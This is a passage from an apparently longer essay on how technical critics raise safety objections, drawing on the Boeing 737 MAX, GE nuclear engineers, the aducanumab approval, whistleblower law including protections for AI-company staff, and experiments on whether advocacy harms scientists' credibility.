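A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air gave false readings, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the airplane's two sensors of this kind.

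Some people inside Boeing had identified that danger or come close to it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic." Boeing did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about the result. In December 2015, an employee in the group responsible for stability and control asked by email whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. The chairman of a House committee entered a slide about the email into the record of a 2019 hearing.

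Boeing's engineers answered that pilots would recognize the problem as a runaway stabilizer and switch off its motor, as they had long trained to do. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew saved the same airplane that way, but only after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening. The test pilot and the engineer had raised the right issue during their ordinary work, and neither is known to have formally objected when Boeing went ahead.

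Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, did press an objection on a related subject. In 2014 he proposed synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates the airplane's speed from other data and can reveal a faulty sensor. Boeing already used a version on its 787. According to Ewbank's later ethics complaint, as reported by HeraldNet, managers rejected the idea twice because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training. Michael Teal, the chief engineer, then rejected it a third time for the same reasons. Boeing had promised airlines that their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training, and any new cockpit system put that at risk.

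Ewbank resigned in 2015, according to AirInsight's *Insight Monday 22 June 2020* (2020), and returned to Boeing in 2018. He filed the complaint after the crashes, and the *Seattle Times* published its contents in October 2019. AJOT's *Boeing Whistle-Blower Faults 'Reckless' FAA Review of 737 Max* reports that FBI and House investigators contacted him only after that. He believes synthetic airspeed might have prevented the crashes, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*. It might have, if Boeing had also programmed MCAS to shut down when the sensors disagreed. But he proposed it as a general safeguard against bad sensor data and was not warning about MCAS in 2014.

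Ed Pierson's warning is the most famous and had the least to do with MCAS. Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington. His emails are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Captain Edward F. Pierson* (2019). On June 9, 2018, with 38 unfinished airplanes parked outside, he wrote to Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, that exhausted workers under pressure were skipping steps. He cited problems such as missed inspections and incomplete paperwork, and said that for the first time he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane. He asked Campbell to remind everyone that quality came before the schedule, and to shut down the production line until workers had finished the airplanes outside.

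Campbell thanked Pierson the next morning and promised the reminder, but did not mention the shutdown. When they met in July, Pierson said that the military would have stopped work over such problems. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military "isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson's follow-up email describes a friendlier meeting, in which Campbell agreed to look for ways to limit overtime and to have engineers examine recent defects.

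Pierson retired that summer. In December, after the Lion Air crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, asking to speak to the company's lead investigator. He said he would go to the authorities if this did not happen by January 7. Boeing's lawyers had two long phone calls with him, and the deadline passed. On February 14, 2019, one of the lawyers wrote that neither production records nor data from airplanes in service suggested hidden defects. Pierson replied that this was not sufficient. The second crash came less than a month later. AVweb's *Whistleblower Testifies on Unsafe Conditions at Boeing 737 Factory* reports that he contacted the NTSB, the FAA and the Department of Transportation only after that crash, and found their responses "lackluster" or got none.

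No investigation has established a link between what Pierson warned about and the Lion Air crash, though the House report makes his warning look like a prediction by placing it directly before the crash. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the Lion Air flight was a secondhand part that a Florida company had rebuilt and an Indonesian mechanic had installed the day before. Pierson reasonably asks why the sensors Boeing had installed on both new airplanes failed so soon. Boeing called the suggested link "completely unfounded," according to KIRO 7. Stopping the production line in 2018 would have given workers a rest, but it would not have changed the MCAS software.

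Pierson's actual warning fits a later accident better. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the NTSB found that the airplane had left Renton without the four bolts needed to hold the panel in place. Workers had opened it for a repair without recording that they had. Pierson had described incomplete paperwork as one of the factory's breakdowns more than five years earlier, although it doesn't follow that conditions there were the same in 2024.

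Boeing also had evidence that employees were reluctant to object. *Chairs DeFazio, Larsen Send Letter to Colleagues* reports that in a November 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered employees who carried out safety checks on the FAA's behalf, according to the House report.

### Three engineers leave General Electric

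On February 2, 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned as managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, after more than fifty years at the company between them. They volunteered for the campaign for Proposition 15, a state ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear plants unless the legislature was satisfied about safety, waste and compensation for accidents. Two weeks after resigning, they testified before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

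Bridenbaugh had the most specific objection. He had been managing a review of the Mark I, a General Electric containment building whose designers had not fully allowed for the force of steam rushing into its pool of water after a pipe break. He thought the affected plants should shut down until engineers had shown that the structures would hold. The NRC judged the remaining safety margin large enough for the plants to keep running during further study, and their owners later reinforced the buildings. The Mark I reactors that failed at Fukushima in 2011 had lost their cooling for hours or days. That was a different problem from the sudden forces in Bridenbaugh's review, though many people said the failures showed the engineers had been right.

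Supporters of nuclear power attacked the engineers' motives, which had no bearing on whether steam could damage a Mark I. All three engineers had ties to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a spiritual movement based near San Francisco, whose members had set up a group to campaign for Proposition 15 and helped to publicize the resignations. The engineers' critics could fairly say that the event had been staged for the campaign. Minor's resignation letter also made the attack easier by describing nuclear reactors and weapons as a danger to all life on the planet, which is a moral conviction rather than a finding about reactor design.

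In June, Californians rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. Days earlier, Governor Jerry Brown had signed a milder set of laws, one of which barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. This gave California a stricter rule on waste than most states had, but it is hard to credit the engineers with much of this, because the legislature had been holding hearings on the subject before they resigned.

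Resigning gave the three men a national audience that they would not have had as employees, but Bridenbaugh could no longer influence the Mark I review from inside General Electric. They kept some technical influence by setting up a consulting firm and spending years advising state governments and intervenors.

### The aducanumab advisers

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

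The FDA presented the evidence to its outside advisers on November 6, 2020. The agency's clinical reviewers viewed it favorably, but its statistical reviewer did not. Asked whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten advisers voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway through accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The agency chose the reduction in plaque as its marker. Its officials had told the advisers in November that they were not using plaque in this way, so the committee never voted on the reason for the approval.

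Three members, the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman and the Harvard physician Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days. Knopman had worked on one of the trials and had not voted. Kesselheim called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history." He had advised the FDA in 2016, when it approved the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen despite its advisers' doubts, and he complained that the agency had now disregarded a committee twice.

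The FDA defended the approval on the grounds that patients had a fatal disease and no treatment that acted on its underlying biology, and that Biogen would have to run another trial. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes plaque, later slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial and received full approval in 2023. That result makes plaque, the marker the FDA relied on, more credible than many critics allowed, though it does not show that aducanumab works.

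In July 2021 the FDA narrowed the label of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, to patients in the early stages of the disease. Several large hospitals refused to give the drug, and European regulators declined to approve it. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen had halved its initial price of $56,000 a year, but few patients received the drug. In January 2024 the company announced that it would discontinue Aduhelm, and said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

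The resignations probably mattered less than the documents already available. The advisers had voted in public, and the FDA had published its statistician's criticism, so Medicare and the hospitals could judge the case without trusting the people who resigned. The price alone would also have made Medicare examine the drug closely. The resignations drew attention quickly and supplied quotable criticism, but the three advisers gave up their votes on the next Alzheimer's drugs. They risked much less than the General Electric engineers, because advising the FDA was a part-time role and they kept their university and hospital jobs.

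### Procedures that require an answer

Applegate's managers were free not to act on his memorandum, and Campbell was free to thank Pierson and keep the production line running. A formal dissent procedure is meant to prevent both outcomes by requiring a particular official to reply.

NRC employees can challenge an agency decision by filing a differing professional opinion. A panel that was not involved in the decision reviews it, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the procedure to argue that the plant should not run until its owner had dealt properly with new information about nearby earthquake faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but he got a reasoned answer that outsiders could read and criticize.

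The FDA has a similar procedure. In 2016 Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, formally appealed his superior Janet Woodcock's decision to approve eteplirsen, arguing that the trial evidence was far too weak. The commissioner, Robert Califf, sided with Woodcock, and the FDA published the dispute. Unger stayed at the agency. Unlike Applegate's memorandum, which was kept in his employer's files, Unger's appeal gave other scientists and insurers a detailed case against the drug.

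Whistleblower laws do more to protect critics from retaliation than to support their arguments. Congress protected nuclear workers in 1978. Its main response to the 737 MAX crashes, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, extended airline workers' existing protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* reproduces letters that Ewbank, Pierson and FAA engineers sent to Congress. Despite the 2020 act, an expert panel ordered by Congress found in February 2024 that Boeing's reporting system still left employees open to retaliation, partly because managers who evaluated their work could also investigate their concerns.

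Legal remedies are often slow and uncertain. Richard Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, found that in the first three years of a law protecting employees who report corporate fraud, only 3.6 percent of complainants won relief at the first stage. Some of the losing complaints were surely weak, so the figure doesn't show how many deserving employees lost. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that in 82 percent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person was fired, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. Their sample contains only frauds that became public, so it leaves out employees whose companies quietly fixed the problem.

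Staff at AI companies had little whistleblower protection until recently. Most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model was often legal. In 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they did not sign agreements never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the condition and released former employees from it.

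California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The law does not specifically protect anyone who goes to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month on any investigation, and brief their directors at least quarterly. The attorney general's first annual summary of such reports is not due until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the law works.

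European law gives more protection to people who go public. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who go public after authorities have failed to act, usually within three months, and allows them to go public at once if the danger is imminent. The directive offers much less help to an employee who objects to a lawful release.

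## Deciding whether to recommend or only to report

A critic has to decide whether to report only the evidence or also recommend what to do about it. Many scientists fear that making recommendations will damage their credibility. In *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, some worried that advocacy would invite accusations of bias and abuse of authority. Others considered it their duty to warn the public and thought that doing so defended the credibility of science. Experiments since 2014 suggest that the damage is usually smaller than scientists fear, at least with the public.

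### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles a scientist can take in a policy dispute. A pure scientist publishes research and leaves its use to others. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular decision. An honest broker sets out the available options and their consequences, then leaves the choice to others.

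In the reactor cooling dispute, a pure scientist would have published the Oak Ridge findings on brittle cladding. An arbiter would have told a licensing board, if it asked, that the AEC's temperature limit did not prevent the damage. An advocate would have asked the AEC to stop licensing reactors. An honest broker would have compared the likely costs of waiting for better tests, running the plants at lower power, and shutting them down.

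Critics who only report findings or answer questions leave other people to decide what the evidence implies, though this can look like the safe choice. The FDA's advisers on aducanumab answered the questions the agency put to them, and the agency then approved the drug on a ground it had never asked them to vote on. The AEC used Lauben's and Cottrell's silence about a shutdown as an argument against Ralph Nader's petition. A scientist who reports a danger without recommending action can expect some officials to take that as consent.

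The honest broker's role suits a committee better than a lone critic. A critic who has already concluded that a product is too dangerous to sell has a preference, and a neutral-looking list of options would hide it. Pielke accepts open advocacy as legitimate, but he objects to scientists who campaign for a decision while claiming only to report the facts.

### Which recommendations lower credibility

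John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional Dr. Dave Wilson and one Facebook post in which he promoted a press interview. According to IFLScience, the biography described him as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. The post came in six versions. The mildest reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. Others discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, endorsed limits on emissions from coal plants, or called for more nuclear power plants.

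Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos reports that the drop was slight. The researchers suggested that some respondents wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change, and so concluded that Wilson did not know his subject. In that post, he asked for more of a contested technology. In the coal post, he asked for restrictions on an industry, which is closer to what technical critics usually want, and this did not measurably lower his credibility.

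Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation. Keeping his recommendations to himself would not have made him more credible to them.

In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) used Wilson again to test whether the content of a recommendation makes a difference. They had 2,453 Americans read a short extract from a newspaper opinion piece on one of four topics. Some read only about a danger. Others also read either a mild proposal for dealing with it or a stricter one that an earlier test had shown to be more controversial. Everyone then rated Wilson from 1 to 8 on nine traits, including competence, honesty and concern for society.

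The table gives the change in his average rating compared with the version that only described the danger. The figures come from Beall, Myers and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), which fixed errors in the original data.

| Topic | Milder proposal | Change | Stricter proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 | Limits on coastal development | +0.26 |
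| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30 | A compulsory measure | −0.01 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medical use | −0.17 |

Only the changes of 0.26 or more, in either direction, were statistically significant, and even those were small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's rating by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

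None of the milder proposals significantly harmed Wilson's credibility. Most of them were warnings or public information, which are also among the mildest things a technical critic can ask for. Of the stricter proposals, only the flu mandate did significant harm. Beall and colleagues suspect this is because a vaccine mandate applies to everybody, while few people own coastal land. If so, a critic who asks for a popular drug to be withdrawn risks more credibility than one who asks for a reactor to run at lower power, though nobody has tested either request.

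Respondents thought Wilson was trying harder to persuade them whenever he proposed anything, but this did not hurt his credibility. They found him more credible if they believed he wanted to serve the public, and proposing the flu mandate weakened that belief. The researchers randomly assigned the proposals but not the beliefs about his motives, so people who already found Wilson credible may have assumed that he meant well.

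### Less objective, but no less honest

Advocacy can affect different parts of credibility in different ways. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, found that 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Respondents considered a hypothetical scientist who did so less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to be acting in society's interest. Because the scientist was hypothetical, these opinions are weaker evidence than the reactions of people who had read something a real scientist had written.

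That exchange may be good for a critic who needs public support. It could be bad at a hearing, where the board wants evidence it can defend as impartial and cares much less whether the witness means well.

Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) tested the same trade-off with 996 Dutch respondents in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*. Each respondent read a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. The neutral version gave the facts. The advocating version added "get rid of those garden tiles!" and mentioned that the professor had removed his own.

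Readers of the advocating version rated the professor as more credible (p = 0.005), mainly because they thought he was more sensitive and more concerned about society. The average gain was at most about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The added sentences also admitted uncertainty and referred to other research, so the experiment can't show which addition helped. A critic who copied only the slogan might not get the same result.

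The professor gained credibility, but garden owners who read the advocating version generally felt no more moved to plant anything than those who read the neutral one. Among those whose gardens were mostly tiled, the neutral text seemed to do slightly better, though that difference could easily be chance. People who worried about climate change found the advocate slightly more credible than the neutral professor, and people who did not worry found him slightly less so.

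### The price of taking a party's side

Scientists lose much more credibility when they reveal a party allegiance. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11 percent less credible. The penalties for moderate Republicans and Democrats were 9 and 7 percent. A second sample of 2,000 people gave much the same results.

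The averages combine respondents who reacted differently depending on their party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists similarly and distrusted Republican-leaning ones. Republicans generally preferred scientists who leaned moderately Republican. The researchers also surveyed 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible and were 40 percent less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. Any penalty for Democratic scientists was too small to distinguish from zero, probably because so many of the journalists were liberal.

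This isn't evidence against making recommendations in general. An audience can guess a scientist's views on many other questions from their party allegiance, but not from their request for another test of a cooling system.

Reporting only the facts does not fully protect a scientist's credibility either. Alabrese and colleagues showed people economists who posted about politically charged subjects but shared only research, and some respondents trusted them less when the research conflicted with the respondents' politics. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that a scientist who only describes the risks of a contested subject, such as marijuana, can seem to be on one political side.

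The 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed predicted a larger penalty for political posts than the experiment found. They thought it more acceptable to express opinions within their own field than outside it, which is a reasonable rule for technical critics too.

### Warnings about AI

Most experiments on AI warnings have measured whether people accept the warning, not what they think of the person giving it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

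Sixty percent of the people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about the general public. The split between newcomers and experts is more useful to a critic. Experts may have already heard the arguments or found them weak, but either way a successful public event did not win them over.

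*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI specialists and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. People who are not worried have less reason to learn these concepts, so the result doesn't show that better explanations would persuade them.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four statements at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each participant did this fifteen times. Statements about jobs did best, followed by statements about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

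A forced ranking can't show that the bottom message fails, because people who find all 18 convincing still have to put one last. The researchers were also campaigners looking for messages that would mobilize people. Respondents only indicated what might move them to sign a petition or contact a representative, and nobody counted how many signed. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own jobs with political action.

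A critic whose evidence concerns a model's ability to help make weapons can follow this ranking and gain attention by talking about unemployment, but has no special expertise in that subject. The ranking also does not settle the dispute over how boldly to speak about AI, because it does not measure what people think of a speaker who holds back an alarming belief.

There is little direct evidence on whether people believe company insiders more than outsiders. Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) contains raw data from an experiment that could help. In the experiment, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and were asked how credible they found it. The June 2026 release does not include an analysis, and the experiment did not separate a company's announcement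 from a warning by one of its employees.

People tend to trust speakers who appear to act against their own interest, according to older studies that Beall and colleagues review. An engineer who gives up a salary to warn about an employer's model clearly does so. The same review cites a finding that the public trusts university scientists more than privately funded ones. In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42 percent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. An executive who warns about AI while selling it probably faces that distrust without gaining the trust that comes from giving something up.

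Results from climate science may not transfer to AI. Walter and colleagues found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mostly because they think AI science causes unintended consequences. But their views of AI scientists depend less on politics. A safety researcher who warns about unintended consequences might benefit from the public's suspicion of AI science or be subject to it. Either way, the researcher has more to lose by taking a party's side than a climate scientist whose audience is already divided by party.

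### Nobody argued back

Wilson, the scientist in the experiments, had no past mistakes and no enemies. Respondents encountered him once, for a few minutes, and nobody told them he was wrong, which Beall and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Real critics have faced stronger opposition. Henry Kendall spent nearly two weeks under cross-examination, and the AEC sent the press a rebuttal of Gofman and Tamplin. A well-funded opponent can spend months calling a scientist an activist and can quote any recommendation the scientist has made. The experiments therefore probably underestimate the damage advocacy does to a scientist's credibility, though nobody knows by how much.

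The topics were also mostly uncontroversial. Almost nobody campaigns in favor of garden tiles, for example. The professor's ratings were also already so high that they had little room to rise. Van Sebille and colleagues suggest repeating the study with a more controversial topic. When the Kotcher study came out, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed it but warned that it should "not be mistaken as a green light" for saying anything without considering the consequences, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

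For technical critics, the largest gap in these experiments is that the participants were members of the public, and occasionally journalists, but not regulators or the engineers who would have to change the product. Regulators and engineers can check the work and may care little about a scientist's warmth. They may also have formal reasons to discount an advocate, since agencies sometimes exclude experts who have already taken a public position. A critic whose case will go before an advisory committee should therefore not rely on these results.

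### Keeping the finding apart from the recommendation

For critics who have decided to recommend something, the most useful experiments compare two ways of recommending it. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) examined three German disputes, over closing schools during the coronavirus pandemic, banning domestic flights, and shooting wolves that enter residential areas. Participants gave their own opinion, then read a news item in which a scientist reported research and supported one side or the other.

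In half of the versions, the scientist spoke as what the researchers call an epistocrat, someone who claims that the research proves the policy right and leaves nothing to debate. In the others, the scientist presented the policy as a reasonable option and acknowledged that one discipline covers only part of the problem. The second style increased trust in the scientist and the findings, mainly among people whose preferences the advice challenged most, the group a critic of a popular product most needs to reach.

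The researchers call the second style "honest broker", but the scientist using it still favored a particular policy. In Pielke's terms, that scientist was closer to an open advocate who admitted the limits of the evidence. The experiment therefore does not support withholding recommendations.

Beall and colleagues describe a study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which persuasive messages reduced trust when people expected climate scientists to inform them, and increased it when they expected persuasion. Labeling a recommendation as one should therefore help, because readers will then expect persuasion. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, found that people trusted a scientist more, and were more inclined to follow the scientist's advice, when the scientist was described as intellectually humble rather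 than the opposite. Part of that difference may come from people distrusting arrogance, which a critic can avoid without making a show of modesty.

A critic should state the finding, then the recommendation, and then the value judgment that connects them. Frances Kelsey's case against thalidomide can be separated into these parts. Her finding was that Merrell had no data on women who took the drug in early pregnancy. Her recommendation was not to approve it until the company had some. The judgment connecting them was that a new sleeping pill was not worth an unknown risk to a fetus when other sleeping drugs were available.

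Merrell could dispute that judgment by pointing to the danger of barbiturates, without disputing the finding. Officials could then weigh the two dangers, and anyone who sided with Merrell would still have had to admit that the pregnancy data were missing. The drawback for the critic is that the statement is longer and includes a value judgment that opponents can attack and journalists may leave out. But if Kelsey had told Merrell in 1961 that science had proved thalidomide unsafe in pregnancy, the company could have asked for the proof, and she had none.

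## Disclosing interests and choosing allies

When a critic openly states a value judgment, listeners wonder what else might have motivated it. Most suspect money first, but they may also bring up the critic's old statements or current allies.

### A vote on birth control pills

In December 2011 the FDA asked two of its advisory committees, sitting together, whether the benefits of birth control pills containing the synthetic hormone drospirenone outweighed their risks. The best known were Bayer's Yaz and Yasmin. Several studies had found more blood clots among women taking drospirenone pills than among women on older pills, and a clot that travels to the lungs can kill.

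Sidney Wolfe, a physician who directed health research at the consumer group Public Citizen, had served on one of the committees for more than three years. According to his statement that week, *Removal of Consumer Advocate From December 8 Advisory Committee Meeting*, the agency phoned less than 48 hours before the meeting to exclude him for an "intellectual conflict of interest," meaning a bias that comes from a position already taken in public rather than from money. His group's newsletter had told readers not to use either drug.

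After Wolfe protested, the FDA offered to let him speak but not vote, the same terms it gives the drug industry's representative. Wolfe says he declined, but Gaffney (2012), summarizing *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting for the trade press, reports that he eventually took part without a vote.

The members voted 15 to 11 that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 21 to 5 for stronger wording about clots on the label. POGO's *FDA Advisors on Yaz and Yasmin Have Industry Ties* (2012), a letter from a watchdog group to the head of the FDA, identified four voters with past or current ties to companies that had a stake in the result. All four had voted yes. Without them the vote would have been tied at 11, and Wolfe would presumably have broken the tie by voting no.

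That calculation treats four different ties as equal. One member had received $6,200 from Bayer for a day and a half of advice in October 2010. Another had run a study of a different product for Barr, which signed a licensing deal with Bayer only after she had submitted the results for publication. If the FDA had excluded only Bayer's paid adviser, the vote would have been 14 to 11. Three of the four told POGO that their ties had not affected their votes, and the paid adviser declined to comment. One of the three, Anne Burke, had also given a respectable medical reason for her vote, which was that the risk of clots on these pills was still lower than in pregnancy.

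The FDA defended itself by saying that it had found no financial interest serious enough to bar anyone, and that the law kept members' disclosure forms confidential (Gaffney, 2012, *FDA Responds to Conflict of Interest Uproar*). It added that it had granted waivers for conflicts to 1 percent of participants in 2011, down from 15 percent in 2007. That drop could mean that fewer advisers had conflicts, or that the agency counted fewer ties as conflicts. The agency had issued no waivers for this meeting.

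There is a reasonable case for excluding someone like Wolfe. To change his mind, he would have had to vote against his own newsletter, while a doctor who has privately stopped prescribing a drug can change her mind without anyone noticing. He had accepted a version of this argument when he stepped aside from four earlier meetings because Public Citizen had petitioned the FDA to ban the drugs under discussion. But he distinguished being a party to a case from having an opinion about it. He argued that doctors on the committee had surely made up their minds about prescribing Yaz, and that a rule against informed opinions would leave the agency with uninformed advisers.

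Not every scientist would accept that last step. The physicist Richard Garwin, a government adviser for decades, says in *Physicists and Effective Public Policy* (2012) that he prefers committees of people who have excelled in other fields. He thinks recognized experts in the subject are too likely to have conflicts of interest and to stick to conventional wisdom. Choosing members this way might well have excluded both Wolfe and Bayer's adviser.

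The FDA was stricter with the kind of bias that was easier to correct for. Anybody could read Wolfe's newsletter and discount his vote, but nobody at the meeting told the public about the other four. The pills stayed on sale, and in April 2012 the agency added to their labels that some studies had found up to three times the risk of clots.

### The 28 drugs

Public Citizen's *Sidney Wolfe, M.D. (1937-2024)* credits Wolfe with "forcing 28 dangerous medications off the market." Many doctors viewed his career less favorably. BU School of Public Health's *FDA Watchdog Will Deliver 2014 Shine Lecture on Wednesday* (2014) recalls a Boston doctor who once snapped, "Is there any drug Sid Wolfe likes?" Wolfe replied that his group had "really only questioned a handful" of all the drugs approved in 40 years, and only when a drug had no advantage over others on sale.

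The 28 and the handful are hard to interpret without a count of all the warnings. If 28 drugs had gone out of 35 the group asked the FDA to ban, it would be an excellent judge of drugs, but if it had asked for 280 bans, the doctor's joke would be close to the truth. Some misses are on record. Public Citizen petitioned in 2004 to ban the cholesterol drug Crestor, but the FDA refused, and Crestor became one of the most widely prescribed drugs in the country. The group also petitioned against the diabetes drug Avandia. The FDA restricted it in 2010 over heart risks, then lifted most of the restrictions in late 2013, after a second look at a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. The Boston University article, published a few months later, still lists Avandia among the dangers the group had pointed out.

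To make its record informative, Public Citizen would have to list every drug it asked the FDA to ban, the date of each request, and what later evidence found about the drug. Whether a drug is still on sale is a poor substitute for that evidence, because companies withdraw safe drugs that don't sell and regulators sometimes leave bad ones on the market. The list should also include the dangerous drugs the group never warned about.

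### Two critics of Tesla

In October 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, chose Missy Cummings as its senior adviser for safety. Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, studied how people supervise automated machines and had often criticized Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla." Thousands of Tesla supporters signed a petition against the appointment, and some people sent her threats.

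The objectors had also found a financial interest. Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish company that made sensors and other driver-assistance parts for carmakers. One of the technologies it worked on was lidar, a type of laser sensor that Musk had publicly scorned. This complaint was legitimate and had an ordinary remedy, since people who join the government routinely give up such positions. The complaint about her opinions is harder to remedy, because if criticizing the best-known product in a field disqualifies a specialist, the regulator can hire only specialists who have never criticized it.

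Cummings recused herself from Tesla matters while she worked at NHTSA, so the agency lost her advice on a system it was already investigating. But when the agency's work led Tesla to recall more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, the company could not plausibly blame her. Recusal makes sense when the regulator has other competent people and expects a legal fight.

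Dan O'Dowd had a more direct commercial interest. His company, Green Hills Software, sells operating systems for aircraft, weapons and cars, and some of its customers compete with Tesla. In 2021 he founded the Dawn Project, which campaigned to ban Tesla's Full Self-Driving software from public roads. He bought a full-page newspaper advertisement and ran for the Senate in California on that single issue, winning about 1 percent of the primary vote. In 2023 he paid for a Super Bowl commercial.

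O'Dowd never hid his business. He presented himself as someone who built software that did not fail, so every attack on Tesla also advertised Green Hills. In August 2022 the Dawn Project released a video of a Tesla repeatedly running down a child-sized mannequin. Tesla demanded that he take it down, and the company's fans said the software had not been switched on. He answered with more footage and a sworn statement from the driver. Some Tesla owners then ran their own tests, one of them with a real child, which NHTSA warned people not to do.

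The exchange settled little, because O'Dowd had chosen the road, the mannequin and which runs to publish. A test run by someone with no stake, on a course both sides had agreed to, would have been much harder to dismiss. He was right that the software had serious faults. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars after NHTSA found that Full Self-Driving could run stop signs and cross intersections unsafely. But Tesla carried out the recall with a software update, and the government did not impose the ban he wanted.

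### Pilots and the second seat

Long flights usually carry three or four pilots so that two can be at the controls while others rest. Airbus and some airlines have worked on a plan to carry only two, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Pilots' unions in Europe and the United States have campaigned hard against it. They say two pilots catch each other's mistakes. Their members would also lose many jobs under the plan.

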